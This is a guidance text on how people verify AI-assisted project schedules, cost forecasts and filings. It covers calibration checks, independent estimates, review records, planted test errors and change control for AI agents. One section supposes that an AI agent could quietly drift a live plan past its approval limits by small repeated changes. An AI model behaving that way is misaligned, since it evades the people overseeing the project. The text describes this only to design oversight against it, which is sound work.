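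Many tools attach a confidence level to a date. For 80 per cent confidence, a planner can simulate the schedule thousands of times with different durations and find the date by which the project finishes in 80 per cent of the runs. Every run uses the same activities and usually the same calendars, so the percentage doesn't account for mistakes in either.

The organisation can test these percentages against its own history. A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so projects should meet about 80 per cent of the dates to which it gave 80 per cent confidence. With a small number of projects, chance alone can push the result up or down. If a calibrated tool gives n such dates, the probability that projects meet exactly k of them is:

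C(n, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k projects from n. Adding up these probabilities for low values of k shows how poor a result has to be before it casts doubt on the tool.

| Past dates with 80% confidence | Dates met, on average, if the tool is calibrated | Result that should raise doubt | Chance of that result if the tool is calibrated | Chance of that result if projects really meet only 60% of its dates |
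|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 or fewer met | 3% | 37% |
| 20 | 16 | 12 or fewer met | 3% | 58% |
| 50 | 40 | 34 or fewer met | 3% | 90% |

More often than not, a check against ten past dates would fail to flag a tool that is right only 60 per cent of the time. An organisation with few projects could combine its records with those of similar organisations or ask the vendor for dated forecasts and their outcomes.

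An unfinished project whose date has passed counts as a miss. Leaving it out would make the tool look more accurate than it is, because the most delayed projects are the ones still running. The formula treats each project as a separate test, so it is less reliable when one cause, such as a shortage of electricians, delays several projects at once. If projects met all 20 dates, the tool is probably allowing too much time, because a calibrated tool would produce that result only about 1 per cent of the time.

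A calibrated tool can still be too vague to use. For example, it might forecast a 50 per cent chance that a project will finish by March, but not reach 80 per cent until 14 months later. Both forecasts may be accurate, but the sponsor can't do much with them.

### Checking a filing

The verifier traces every figure and opens every source to check that it exists and supports the sentence that cites it.

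The reviewer traces each figure back to a source the AI tool did not write, such as a survey, an invoice or a signed agreement. She repeats any calculation and checks the units and the date. If she can't find where a figure came from, the author should remove it, even if it looks about right. She should also compare the filing with the outside body's list of required contents, since tracing figures won't reveal omissions.

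The project manager has to plan time for this check. If a filing has 20 sources that take ten minutes each and 60 figures that take five minutes each, the check will take more than eight hours, which is too long for the afternoon before the deadline.

### When an AI agent wants to change the live plan

The verifier has to check an agent's change before it takes effect. A simple way to ensure this is to let the agent edit only a copy of the plan. The planner sends the verifier a list of the differences, including any effect on the critical path and float. The verifier checks them with the people whose work would move, and the project manager decides whether to update the live plan.

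GAO's general advice on changing schedules suits agents well. When a team tries to recover lost time, GAO advises it to archive the schedule before the change, document what it did, recalculate the critical path and judge whether the new path is reasonable. Each approved version should also have a number. The team can then restore the old plan if the change turns out badly, but it can't recall a message the agent has already sent to a supplier. Permission to edit a copy of the schedule should therefore not include permission to send notices or place orders.

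The US Census Bureau ran a strict version of this process for the 2010 census. Its managers approved about 300 changes between May 2008, when they set the master schedule, and GAO's report of November 2009. Even corrections to known errors needed approval. An AI agent might propose 300 changes in a morning, and a manager who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them.

GAO allows simpler projects to require approval only for changes to key milestones or high-level activities. A project could adapt this by letting the planner accept small changes from the agent, such as moving tasks by no more than two days without changing the completion date or affecting anyone outside the team. The verifier and the project manager would handle everything else.

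The project team should measure these limits from the baseline, the approved version of the schedule used to judge progress. If it measures them from the previous version, an agent that moves a task by two days a week can move it by 20 days in ten weeks without exceeding the limit. GAO warns that, without change control, staff may "continually revise the schedule to match performance", which makes it hard for managers to see how the project is really doing. An agent told to keep the plan up to date could do the same much faster.

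### One wrong calendar at a station

In this invented example, a rail company plans to refurbish a station from January 2027 while trains keep running. An AI tool drafts the schedule and uses it to forecast a cost of £18.4 million and an 80 per cent chance of finishing by 30 June 2028. The company needs the forecast for a funding request and for a filing to the rail regulator on when passengers will have step-free access again.

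Rebuilding the platform edges will take 60 night shifts. The tool scheduled 12 weeks for the job because it used a calendar from an earlier project at a closed station, where crews worked five nights a week. At this station, crews can work on the platform edges only two nights a week under the access agreement, so the job will take 30 weeks.

The planner, as preparer, confirms that the schedule covers the whole scope and that every task has the right links. She doesn't compare the calendar with the access agreement. The construction manager should check the schedule, but the team treats it as a working draft and never sends it to him.

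A cost engineer from another project verifies the forecast. She finds that the cost data is only two weeks old and that the prices match current quotations. She then compares the forecast duration of 18 months with those of 12 earlier station refurbishments, which took 15 to 24 months. The true duration, about 21 months, is also within that range, so her comparison can't reveal the error and she passes the forecast.

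Because errors in the funding request and the filing would be costly and both would be hard to withdraw, the company also asks an independent estimator, who reports to the finance director, to check the tool's schedule. He makes his own estimate before looking at it. He works out from the drawings that the platform edges need 60 shifts, then asks the operations team how many nights a week are available for the work. They send him the access agreement, and he catches the error.

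| | AI forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Night shifts a week | 5 | 2 |
| Time to rebuild the platform edges | 12 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Completion date | 30 June 2028 | 6 October 2028 |
| Cost | £18.4 million | £19.03 million |

The platform work takes 18 weeks longer than the tool allowed. The work had four weeks of float, so the whole project finishes 14 weeks late. Running the site costs £45,000 a week, so the delay adds £630,000. The 80 per cent confidence level did not account for this error, because every run of the simulation used the wrong calendar.

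The sponsor, as accountable owner, can now choose whether to ask for a third night each week. With it, the platform work would take 20 weeks and the project would finish on 28 July, at an extra site cost of £180,000 plus the cost of the additional access. She asks for the third night, but nobody has agreed to it yet, so the funding request and the filing use October and £19.03 million.

The verifier of the filing then traces the October date back to the access agreement. If the estimator had missed the error, the verifier could still have caught it, but only by going back that far. If she had stopped at the forecast, she would have seen 30 June in both the forecast and the filing and concluded that the date was right.

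The construction manager knows when his crews can work, so he could have found the mistake weeks earlier, probably within minutes of seeing the schedule. The company should have sent it to him as soon as it decided to base a funding request on it.

### Teams of three or four people

A small team can't give every role to a different person, and it doesn't need to. Gaube and colleagues treat the parts of an oversight arrangement as roles, so one person may fill several, but it matters which roles the team combines.

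Suppose a village hall committee wants £90,000 for a new roof. The project manager drafts the grant application with a chatbot. The treasurer checks each figure against the roofers' quotations and confirms that the dates fit the hall's bookings. The chair then decides whether to send it. If there were no chair, the treasurer could make that decision too, provided she understood the quotations well enough to test them. The project manager could also make it, as long as the treasurer checked the draft and he couldn't send it while she had an unresolved objection.

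The person who prepares an application this important should not also verify it. If nobody else is available, the committee could swap an hour or two of checking with a neighbouring charity. It could also pay a surveyor for half a day to check the part the committee understands least, such as whether the quotations include scaffolding.

Someone who works alone can at least write down her own estimate before running the tool, then compare both figures with a supplier's quotation. This is better than rereading the AI's answer, but she should describe it to the funder as her own check rather than an independent one.

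### Suppliers who don't mention AI

A client often can't tell whether a supplier has used AI, and the supplier's managers may not know either. Contracts and the RICS standard can require disclosure, but a client can't rely on every supplier to comply. It is safer for the client to base the amount of checking on how it will use the output. If a supplier's cost forecast will support a funding request, the client needs its own verifier, whether an estimator or a chatbot produced the figures.

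The client should ask for files it can test. A PDF of a schedule shows dates but not necessarily the links and calendars behind them, so the verifier needs the original scheduling file. If the client uses different software, the verifier should check that the links were preserved when the file was converted, which is another of GAO's questions for auditors. To check a report, the verifier needs copies of its sources.

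She can also ask the supplier to explain its work. GAO expects the people in charge of each activity to be able to explain the logic behind their resource estimates. If a supplier's schedule assigns four electricians to a task for six days, someone at the firm should know why. A supplier who can't answer may not have checked the estimate, and the client can reasonably withhold approval without proving that AI was involved.

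A client that learns a supplier used AI without disclosing it should first check the outputs that support decisions it can still change. For instance, it might check the forecast behind a contract it will sign next week before last year's status reports. If it finds an invented source or an outdated price, it should look for the same fault in the supplier's other work.

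## What the review record should contain

Most people who read a review record had no part in the review. An auditor may want to know whether the check took place, and a court may want to know who knew about a mistake. A client has to decide whether to rely on the result. A cost engineer who takes over a forecast needs to know which prices to update. They all need the record to show what the AI tool produced and from what data, what the reviewer compared it with, found and changed, and who decided to use it.

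Auditors of US listed companies must meet a similar test. Under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1215*, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. For a hospital trust's cost forecast, the equivalent reader would be an experienced estimator from another organisation.

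### Why a signature or a tick is not enough

A signature or a tick beside "ledger checked" shows little about the review itself, because the reviewer could have compared every price or only glanced at the total. In the background to *AS 1215* (2004), the PCAOB explained that signed-off audit programmes, the lists of steps that auditors initial as they go, should generally not be the only evidence of the work.

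Auditors must also identify the items they inspected. One PCAOB example is a sample of every 40th sales invoice from October to December, starting with number 452. A later reader can pull the same invoices and repeat the check.

Automatic logs are not enough as a review record because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, a log records that a system produced an output without establishing that the output is correct.

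### What RICS requires

The RICS standard for surveyors requires a named surveyor to take responsibility for a written decision on the reliability of each material output. Pullinger and Rowlands list what the decision must contain. The table applies their list to the earlier example of a quantity surveyor who uses AI to summarise forty subcontractors' quotations.

| Required content | What the surveyor might write |
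|---|---|
| Relevant assumptions | All forty quotations price the same version of the drawings. |
| Key concerns about reliability, including the underlying data | The summary may leave out prices from six scanned quotations. |
| The reason for each concern | In an earlier test, the tool missed figures on scanned pages. |
| Whether anything could lessen each concern | I can read the six quotations myself and add any missing prices. |
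| The effect on overall reliability, and whether the output is fit for its purpose | With those prices added, the summary is reliable enough for the cost report. |

This is a good guide to the surveyor's judgement, but it leaves out much of the evidence behind that judgement. She could cover all five points without listing the quotations she opened, recording the errors she found or keeping the tool's first summary.

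Regulated firms must also keep a written register of each AI system with a material impact on their services, listing its purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review. Before using such a system, the firm must record why AI is the most appropriate tool for the job, although a standing statement can cover repeated uses. The firm must record each decision that a use is material, with its reasons.

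The firm's risk register must cover bias, wrong outputs, gaps in what the firm knows about the system and its training data, and what happens to the data the firm puts in. For each risk, the firm records the likelihood and impact, its plan for managing the risk, how much risk it will accept, progress so far, and a rating such as red, amber or green. The staff who decide how the firm uses AI must update the register at least quarterly.

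These documents could show a client that the firm knew its forecasting tool made mistakes, but not whether anyone had checked a particular forecast. Both registers could be complete and up to date while the trust's £48,316,200 forecast still used June's steel price.

### What a project should add

According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, there is no standard template for recording how an AI tool produced an output. A project team can write a short, numbered record of each check and cite its number in the documents the team already keeps.

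| Item | Why a later reader needs it | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, version, settings and prompt | To find other outputs that may have the same fault | Version history of the plan or forecast |
| Inputs and data cut-off | To see which events the tool couldn't have taken into account | Assumptions log |
| Output as first produced | To see what people changed | Change request, as the "before" version |
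| Changes made | To understand the version in use | Change request, with the reasons |
| Sources checked | To repeat the check | Gate-review file |
| Errors found | To judge both the tool and the check | Gate-review file, and the risk register if they could recur |
| Time spent | To judge whether a full check was possible | PMO's workload records |
| Verifier | To know whom to ask | Responsibility matrix, in a separate row for the check |
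| Accountable owner, decision and date | To know who accepted the remaining risk | Decision log |

The logs that the Government Analysis Function recommends already have room for some of this. Analysts use the assumptions log to state how much each assumption matters and how reliable it is, and the decisions log to record who made each decision, who signed it off, when and why.

The review record should include the AI tool's version because a supplier can update the tool without changing its name. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends recording version information in audit logs. The team should also save the first output, because running the same prompt again may produce a different answer.

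Classifying errors helps the PMO see patterns. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, sorts faults in language model output into hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. It treats poor source data as a separate problem. If most of the errors in a tool's schedules are omissions, the PMO should spend more time comparing the schedules with scope documents. If the errors come from old data, the PMO should update the ledger.

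The record should also include evidence against the final decision. PCAOB rules require auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their conclusions, and to document disagreements within the team. If the verifier thinks a forecast is £2 million too low and the sponsor overrules her, the record should show both views.

### A good record and a poor one

In this invented example, J. Hartley, a cost engineer, checks the forecast for the trust's new cancer building. She may approve it only if it is within 5 per cent of her own estimate.

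| Item | Inadequate record | Adequate record |
|---|---|---|
| Output and use | Cost forecast | Cancer building forecast, version 3, for the board's funding decision on 29 October 2026 |
| Tool and preparer | AI tool | Forecasting tool, version 4.2; T. Bell ran it on 5 October; prompt and settings in file F3 |
| Inputs | Latest data | Cost ledger to 30 June; drawings, revision F |
| First output | Not kept | £48,316,200, saved unedited in file F3 |
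| Sources checked | Supporting documents | Ledger to 30 September; drawings, revision F; quotations Q1 to Q9, for nine of the ten largest costs; final costs of six similar buildings |
| Errors found | Minor errors | Old data: 1,450 tonnes of steel at £2,300 a tonne, now £2,700 (£580,000 too low). Omission: link corridor (£1,240,000) |
| Changes made | Corrected | Version 4 totals £50,136,200, reported as £50.1 million with a range of £43 million to £58 million |
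| Remaining concern | None | No written quotation for piling (£2.1 million); one is due on 20 October. A 20 per cent rise would add £420,000 |
| Finding | Satisfactory | My own estimate, made first, was £50.9 million. Version 3 was outside the 5 per cent limit and version 4 is within it. Suitable for the funding decision but not for a fixed-price contract |
| Verifier and time | Cost team | J. Hartley, 14 hours, 12 to 14 October |
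| Accountable owner | Signed | D. Moss, sponsor. Learned of the gap on 13 October; accepted version 4 on 15 October, subject to the independent estimator's check |

Hartley might have done the same work in both cases, but only the second record lets anyone confirm it. A board member can look up the steel price in the September ledger and multiply the £400 difference by 1,450 tonnes. The first record reduces £1.82 million of corrections to "minor errors" and omits the fact that nobody has confirmed the piling price.

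The detailed record doesn't prove that the forecast is right, since Hartley and the tool both used revision F of the drawings. She could also have lied about her work, but she would have had to invent details that anyone with the ledger could check.

### Wording for the duty and the sign-off

The trust could create Hartley's duty by adding this to her role description:

> You verify the AI-assisted cost forecasts that the sponsor assigns to you by name. For each forecast, you make your own estimate before seeing the tool's figure, trace the ten largest costs to written quotations and compare the prices with the current ledger. You record what you checked, what you found and what you could not check. The sponsor must give you two clear working days and access to these sources. If you lack the time or evidence to do the checks, you must refuse to pass the forecast. Nobody may send a forecast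 to the board without your record. Your manager may treat an unexplained failure to do these checks as a failure to follow an instruction.

Her sign-off should describe what she did:

> I estimated the cost before seeing the tool's figure. I traced nine of the ten largest costs in version 3 to quotations and compared its prices with the September ledger. I could not confirm the piling price. I found two errors and checked that version 4 corrects both. J. Hartley, 14 October 2026

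The sponsor needs a separate statement, because he is approving the forecast and not verifying it:

> I have read J. Hartley's findings, including her concern about the piling price. I accept version 4 for the funding decision, subject to the independent estimator's check. D. Moss, 15 October 2026

Reviewers more commonly write, "I have reviewed this forecast and am satisfied with it." That describes a state of mind, which is harder to disprove than a claim to have carried out a specific check. The New York lawyer's sworn claim that she had checked her citations, for example, was disproved.

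### What records cost

Writing a record takes time that the reviewer could spend checking. A PMO analyst with 10 hours a week for reviews can check 30 status reports at 20 minutes each. If each one also needs a record that takes 15 minutes to write, she can check only 17. With a one-line entry that takes a minute, she can check 28.

Auditors raised a similar objection to the US standard, arguing that having to document everything would add paperwork without improving quality. The PCAOB replied that auditors need not record every conversation or interim conclusion, but must document their procedures, evidence and final conclusions. The same limit would suit projects. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that documentation is the easiest way to support accountability and also the one most easily mistaken for it, so a manager who sees a full file should still ask what the reviewer found.

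AI can reduce the paperwork, but it can also produce a record of a check that never happened. BankBuild's *RICS AI Compliance Hub*, a software vendor's page, advertises RICS compliance records as a by-product of the normal workflow. Software can reliably record facts such as the tool's version and the time of the run, but it can't detect whether a surveyor thought about the quotation open on her screen. The verifier should therefore write the findings herself, even if they are short and badly phrased.

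A detailed record can also expose confidential information. The prompt might include a bidder's prices or a patient's details, and the saved output might repeat them. The record can point to a restricted file instead of copying its contents. RICS tells regulated firms not to upload a client's private and confidential data to an AI system unless the client has consented in writing beforehand and the firm has taken reasonable steps to check that the risk is acceptable. A surveyor who asked a chatbot to tidy up a review record containing such data could break that rule.

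Finally, a lawyer might use the record against the person who wrote it. If the piling costs £3 million, Hartley's note shows that she knew the price was uncertain. But writing less next time can hurt her too. The PCAOB considered a rule, based on Californian law, to presume that undocumented audit work had not been done unless the auditor could prove otherwise. It dropped the presumption after commenters worried about its effect in court, but auditors with gaps in their files still need persuasive evidence that they did the work. A spoken explanation alone is not enough.

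An honest record usually protects a careful reviewer better than a vague one. Hartley's record shows that she told the sponsor about the piling price before he accepted the forecast. It also makes it harder for him to claim later that she approved every figure.

### How long the record should be

The record's length should depend on how people will use the output. A trivial output needs no record, or at most a label. The FRC labels the web version of its AI guidance with a warning that an AI tool converted it from a PDF, that no human has verified the conversion and that readers should refer to the original.

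For a routine status report, one line is enough: "Report 47: all 40 figures compared with the 9 October ledger; item 12 corrected; A. Lowe, 20 minutes." For a dip sample, one record can cover the whole batch if it shows the number of outputs in the batch, how the reviewer selected the sample, which outputs she checked and what she found.

A material output, such as the cancer building forecast, needs a record of about ten lines. If the decision would also be costly and hard to reverse, the team should add the independent checker's own record and copies of the main sources. The record should be more detailed where the check involved more judgement, as in the PCAOB standard. One line is enough to show that a figure matches an invoice, but a reviewer who accepts an estimate of next year's steel price should explain why.

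The record can be shorter when analysts rerun the same analysis. The Government Analysis Function advises them to concentrate on version control and on the data and settings for each run. For a monthly forecast, the team could write a full record in the first month, then note only what has changed and what the verifier found. If a deadline cuts the checking short, the Analysis Function wants analysts to say so and state the known limitations.

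A short record may also need additions if the output becomes material later. PCAOB rules offer a good model. The auditor records the date of the addition, who prepared it and why, and leaves the earlier entries in place.

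## How to prevent approval without review

A reviewer may approve a document she hasn't checked, even if the project has named her as the reviewer, defined her check and asked for a full record. To prevent this, the project has to change the conditions that make it easy to approve without reviewing.

### Why people approve what they haven't checked

Deadlines are an obvious cause. Suppose the hospital trust's monthly programme report is due at noon on Friday and the AI draft reaches the reviewer at ten, too late for her to check it properly and still send it on time. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little seemed to depend on the output, or when the tool had already done well. Some skipped checks knowingly, and one called this "more of a discipline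 problem". Another said that, when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". A stricter rule might help people who skip checks knowingly, but those who don't notice they are doing it need something to interrupt them.

Many projects also report their status as green, amber or red, and a change from green usually brings questions from the board. A reviewer who finds that a delivery has slipped may have to change a project from green to amber, which nobody between her and the board wants. If the AI tool has already written "on track", it is easiest for her to leave it unchanged.

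Fluent text makes it easier to approve work without reviewing it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. An AI draft can read as smoothly where it is wrong as where it is right, whereas a hurried human draft often shows where its author was unsure.

In a long approval chain, a report can reach the fifth approver with four signatures even though nobody has checked it. The trust should remove any approval step that doesn't include its own check.

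Reviewers usually lose nothing by approving a report they haven't checked. Suppose one report in 20 contains an error that would cost the trust £20,000. Each unchecked report then carries an expected loss of £1,000, while a 20-minute check costs perhaps £15 in staff time. The check is clearly worthwhile for the trust, but the reviewer has to spend the 20 minutes and bears none of the loss if the check is skipped.

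Motivation may explain part of the automation bias in laboratory studies too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that those workers had little reason to review the AI's advice properly. But the experts also knew more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge.

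### Writing an estimate before seeing the AI's

If a cost engineer writes down her own figure before she sees the tool's, she can't just agree with the tool, and she leaves evidence that she did some work. Researchers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known test, run well before most people had used a chatbot. The 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it. The table combines these three forcing designs.

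| Result for identifying the ingredient | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to pause helped them resist wrong advice, but when the advice was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. It also didn't significantly improve their overall results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing also makes people less likely to follow correct advice. Deciding first didn't work significantly better than waiting or clicking, so the experiment supports making people pause more than it supports having them decide first.

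Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of asking people questions about AI-written plans for writing tasks. The 214 participants judged five plans and drafts, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

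People given questions about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people given "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than people given no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumptions questions to less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing between prompts.

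The method is likely to work better for a forecast than these experiments suggest, though none of them tested this or gave people a cost ledger. An engineer can work out an independent figure for the cancer building from drawings and quotations, while someone guessing at carbohydrates has only a first impression. Before opening a draft schedule, the reviewer could list the ten activities she expects it to contain.

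The main weakness of having a reviewer make her own estimate is that a proper one can take days. She could also look at the tool's figure and then write down something close to it. The PMO can prevent this by holding back the AI forecast until she has submitted her own. But it can't stop her from knowing the budget, which may influence her just as much.

### Planting known errors

Airports already test reviewers while they work. Baggage screeners see real weapons so rarely in X-ray images that they become more inclined to answer that nothing is there. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener responds, learns whether she was right and carries on.

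*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught an average of 88 per cent of the projected weapons. Earlier studies found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. At many airports, a screener whose rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

The method measures detection well only if the planted images look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to spot these flaws instead of weapons, so the 88 per cent may not match the share of real weapons they would catch.

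Realistic errors are also hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten research papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy to find that the test couldn't distinguish good reviewers from poor ones. Making better errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, which is another reason for a PMO to plant omissions.

Planting errors in project documents risks letting a forgotten one reach the live plan. The EU's aviation security rules (EUR-Lex, 2023) offer several safeguards that a PMO could adapt.

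| Airport rule | Project equivalent |
|---|---|
| Projection must not interfere with the X-ray machine's normal working | Errors go only into a review copy that nobody can publish or import into the plan |
| The screener sees a message after a hit, a miss or a false alarm | The reviewer learns of the planted error as soon as she submits her review |
| A named administrator manages the system, and only authorised people can control it | One named person plants the errors and keeps a restricted list of them |
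| The authority checks that images are realistic and up to date | A subject expert confirms that each error is plausible and that the available sources would expose it |
| The system stores each screener's results for at least 12 months | The PMO keeps individual results, with limits on who can see them |

Several people may handle a project document, so before the PMO releases the clean version, a second person should compare it with the original and tick off every planted error on the list as removed. The clean version must keep the reviewer's corrections of real errors. The trust should never plant errors in a filing or in an AI agent's change to the live plan, because someone could act on them before they are removed.

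A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 44 to 97 per cent. If a team catches 32 of 40, the range narrows to between 64 and 91 per cent, so the PMO should combine results before drawing conclusions.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the team that caught 32 of 40 planted errors also found 12 real ones in the same documents. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the team found about 80 per cent of them, so the documents contained about 15 and about three remain. If the planted errors were easier to find, more than three remain.

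### Asking for evidence instead of a tick

A tick box lets someone approve a claim without opening its source. The form could instead ask for the page that supports the claim and the figure on it. If a flood statement cites a drainage survey, the reviewer would have to find the survey to complete the form honestly, which she can't do if the survey never took place.

Dissanayake and colleagues' controlled experiment shows why the form should specify which evidence to attach. They gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily noticed faults that made an automated check fail. When the check passed despite a fault, they often missed the fault and felt highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, and others saw the evidence but misread it. Similarly, if the form requires only "supporting evidence", a PMO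 reviewer could attach last month's report, which might repeat the same error.

The form must also make checking easier than redoing the work. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. Those studies tested explanations, not sign-off forms, but they suggest that a tool should link each figure to its ledger entry. The reviewer could then enter the ledger's figure before the form shows the tool's. If the form showed both together, she could copy the tool's figure without reading the ledger's.

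A reviewer can't give a page reference for something missing from a schedule, so the form for a schedule should list the scope items and ask for the number of the activity that covers each one. A reviewer determined to cheat could have a chatbot fill in the form, but a colleague could catch her by opening a few of the pages she listed.

### Time to check and the right to refuse

The project plan should schedule review, with its own duration and a latest start date. If the programme report takes a day to check and is due on Friday, the team should stop changing the AI draft by Thursday morning. The PMO should also cap the number of reports each reviewer handles, and mark any above the cap "not reviewed" instead of letting reviewers approve them.

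Mitchell and colleagues suggest presenting related changes together, so that a reviewer can judge them as a unit. For example, she might open a contractor's ledger once and check ten reports against it. She should still record a result for each report, because a single "approve all" button would make approval without review more likely. Giving reviewers more time doesn't guarantee more checking either, because they can use it for something else.

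The reviewer also needs a safe way to refuse approval. A form with only an "approve" button does not give her the power to prevent harm, and Gaube and colleagues warn that responsibility without that power creates only an illusion of control.

The trust could give the reviewer three options: pass, refuse and "could not check". A refusal would go to a named person outside the project, who must answer within one working day, and the trust would hold the document until that person answered. The accountable owner could overrule the reviewer, but only in writing and under his own name. The reviewer's manager shouldn't count refusals against her in an appraisal.

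A cautious reviewer could refuse too often and hold up the project. The named person can deal with this by asking for the specific fault or missing source behind each refusal. An urgent deadline is harder to deal with. If the funder accepts provisional figures, the trust could send the forecast marked as unverified. Otherwise, the sponsor has to either ask for an extension or overrule the reviewer.

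The case for this protection rests more on argument than on experiment. A practical test is to ask who last refused to approve something and what happened to them. If nobody can remember a refusal, staff may not believe they can refuse.

### Rotation and practice without AI

A planner who never drafts a schedule may forget how to judge one. An interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study complained that "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now wrote all of their code.

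Airport screening offers a precedent for regular practice. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need both initial and repeated computer-based training to reach and maintain a high detection rate. International rules require this training. The EU also requires sniffer dogs and their handlers to train together for at least four hours every six weeks.

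Teaching people about bias has a weaker record. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes on written cases. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' mistakes. A trust with only one training day would probably do better to have its planners practise planning than to teach them about bias.

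Each planner could draft one small schedule a quarter without AI, then compare it with the tool's version. This keeps up the planner's skills and may show what the tool tends to omit. Reviewers could also swap projects every few months, so that they don't get used to one tool's output or become reluctant to embarrass one sponsor. The previous reviewer should stay available for the first few checks, because the new one won't know the project as well.

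### What 198 approvals out of 200 can show

Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for signs that review is weakening. One sign is that reviewers spend less time on each item but approve just as many. Others are that they spend no longer on complex items than on simple ones, or disagree with the tool less often as they tire. A PMO can also track how many errors people find after approval.

In this invented example, the trust's log shows that a reviewer spent an average of 40 seconds on each of 200 status reports and approved 198. A full check would have taken 20 minutes per report. The short review times suggest that she was rubber-stamping, but they don't prove it.

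Her record is perfect if only two of the reports contained errors and she refused both. She may also have compared all 200 with the ledger in a spreadsheet, then opened the approval screen just to enter the results. Dissanayake and colleagues found that no single behaviour consistently showed whether people were reviewing well. Reviewers may read carefully with very few clicks, or click a lot out of habit.

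The PMO should first ask the reviewer how she checked the reports. It should then pick 40 of the 198 approved reports at random and give them to someone who doesn't know why they are being re-checked. At 20 minutes each, this takes a little over 13 hours.

| Result of the re-check | What it suggests about the 198 reports | What it suggests about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in the 40 reports | Probably fewer than 13 contain an error | Very little, because she may have had few errors to find |
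| Errors in 6 of the 40, all visible in the ledger | About 30 contain an error, with a plausible range of 11 to 59 | She probably didn't compare the reports with the ledger, or did it badly |
| Errors in 6 of the 40, none visible in any source she could open | About 30 contain an error, with the same range | She needed better sources or a different method |

If both of her refusals in the second row were right, she would have caught about 2 of 32 faulty reports, or 6 per cent, and only 2 of 13 even at the favourable end of the range. The PMO would have good evidence that the review failed, but it would still have to ask how much time her manager had allowed for it.

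After a clean re-check, the PMO could plant errors in her next batch to find out whether she would catch them.

Errors found later are useful because they are real, but many take months to find and some are never found, so a low count may mean only that nobody has looked.

These figures also become less useful once they are targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the trust demands a refusal rate of at least 5 per cent, reviewers will refuse reports over trivial errors. If it demands five minutes per report, they will leave reports open without reading them. The PMO should use unusual figures to decide where to re-check, not to rank its staff.

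### Gaming, resentment and alert fatigue

Reviewers can defeat planted errors by warning each other or by learning what the fakes look like. To prevent this, the airport rules require a library of images showing weapons in bags, large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same image twice within 12 months. A PMO can't maintain a library like that, but it can give different reviewers different errors, drawn from mistakes its tools have really made. It does no harm if reviewers check every figure because any of them might be planted, since checking is their job.

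Resentment is harder to prevent. Planted errors can feel like a trap, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring review behaviour is workplace surveillance and that an employer might later use the data in appraisals. The trust should tell staff in advance that it plants errors, though not when, and let each reviewer see her own results first. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a rotation or retraining. The scheme would also seem fairer if it tested sponsors' approvals in the same way.

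Too many prompts cause alert fatigue, in which people dismiss warnings without reading them. *Who Does What?* mentions this problem among physicians and cites evidence that forcing designs can make automation bias worse. The remedy is to interrupt people less often. At the trust, only the 12 weekly reports that support a decision need an estimate first. The PMO should also delete any warning that hasn't changed a reviewer's decision in several months, unless it guards against something rare and serious.

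### Which measures to adopt first

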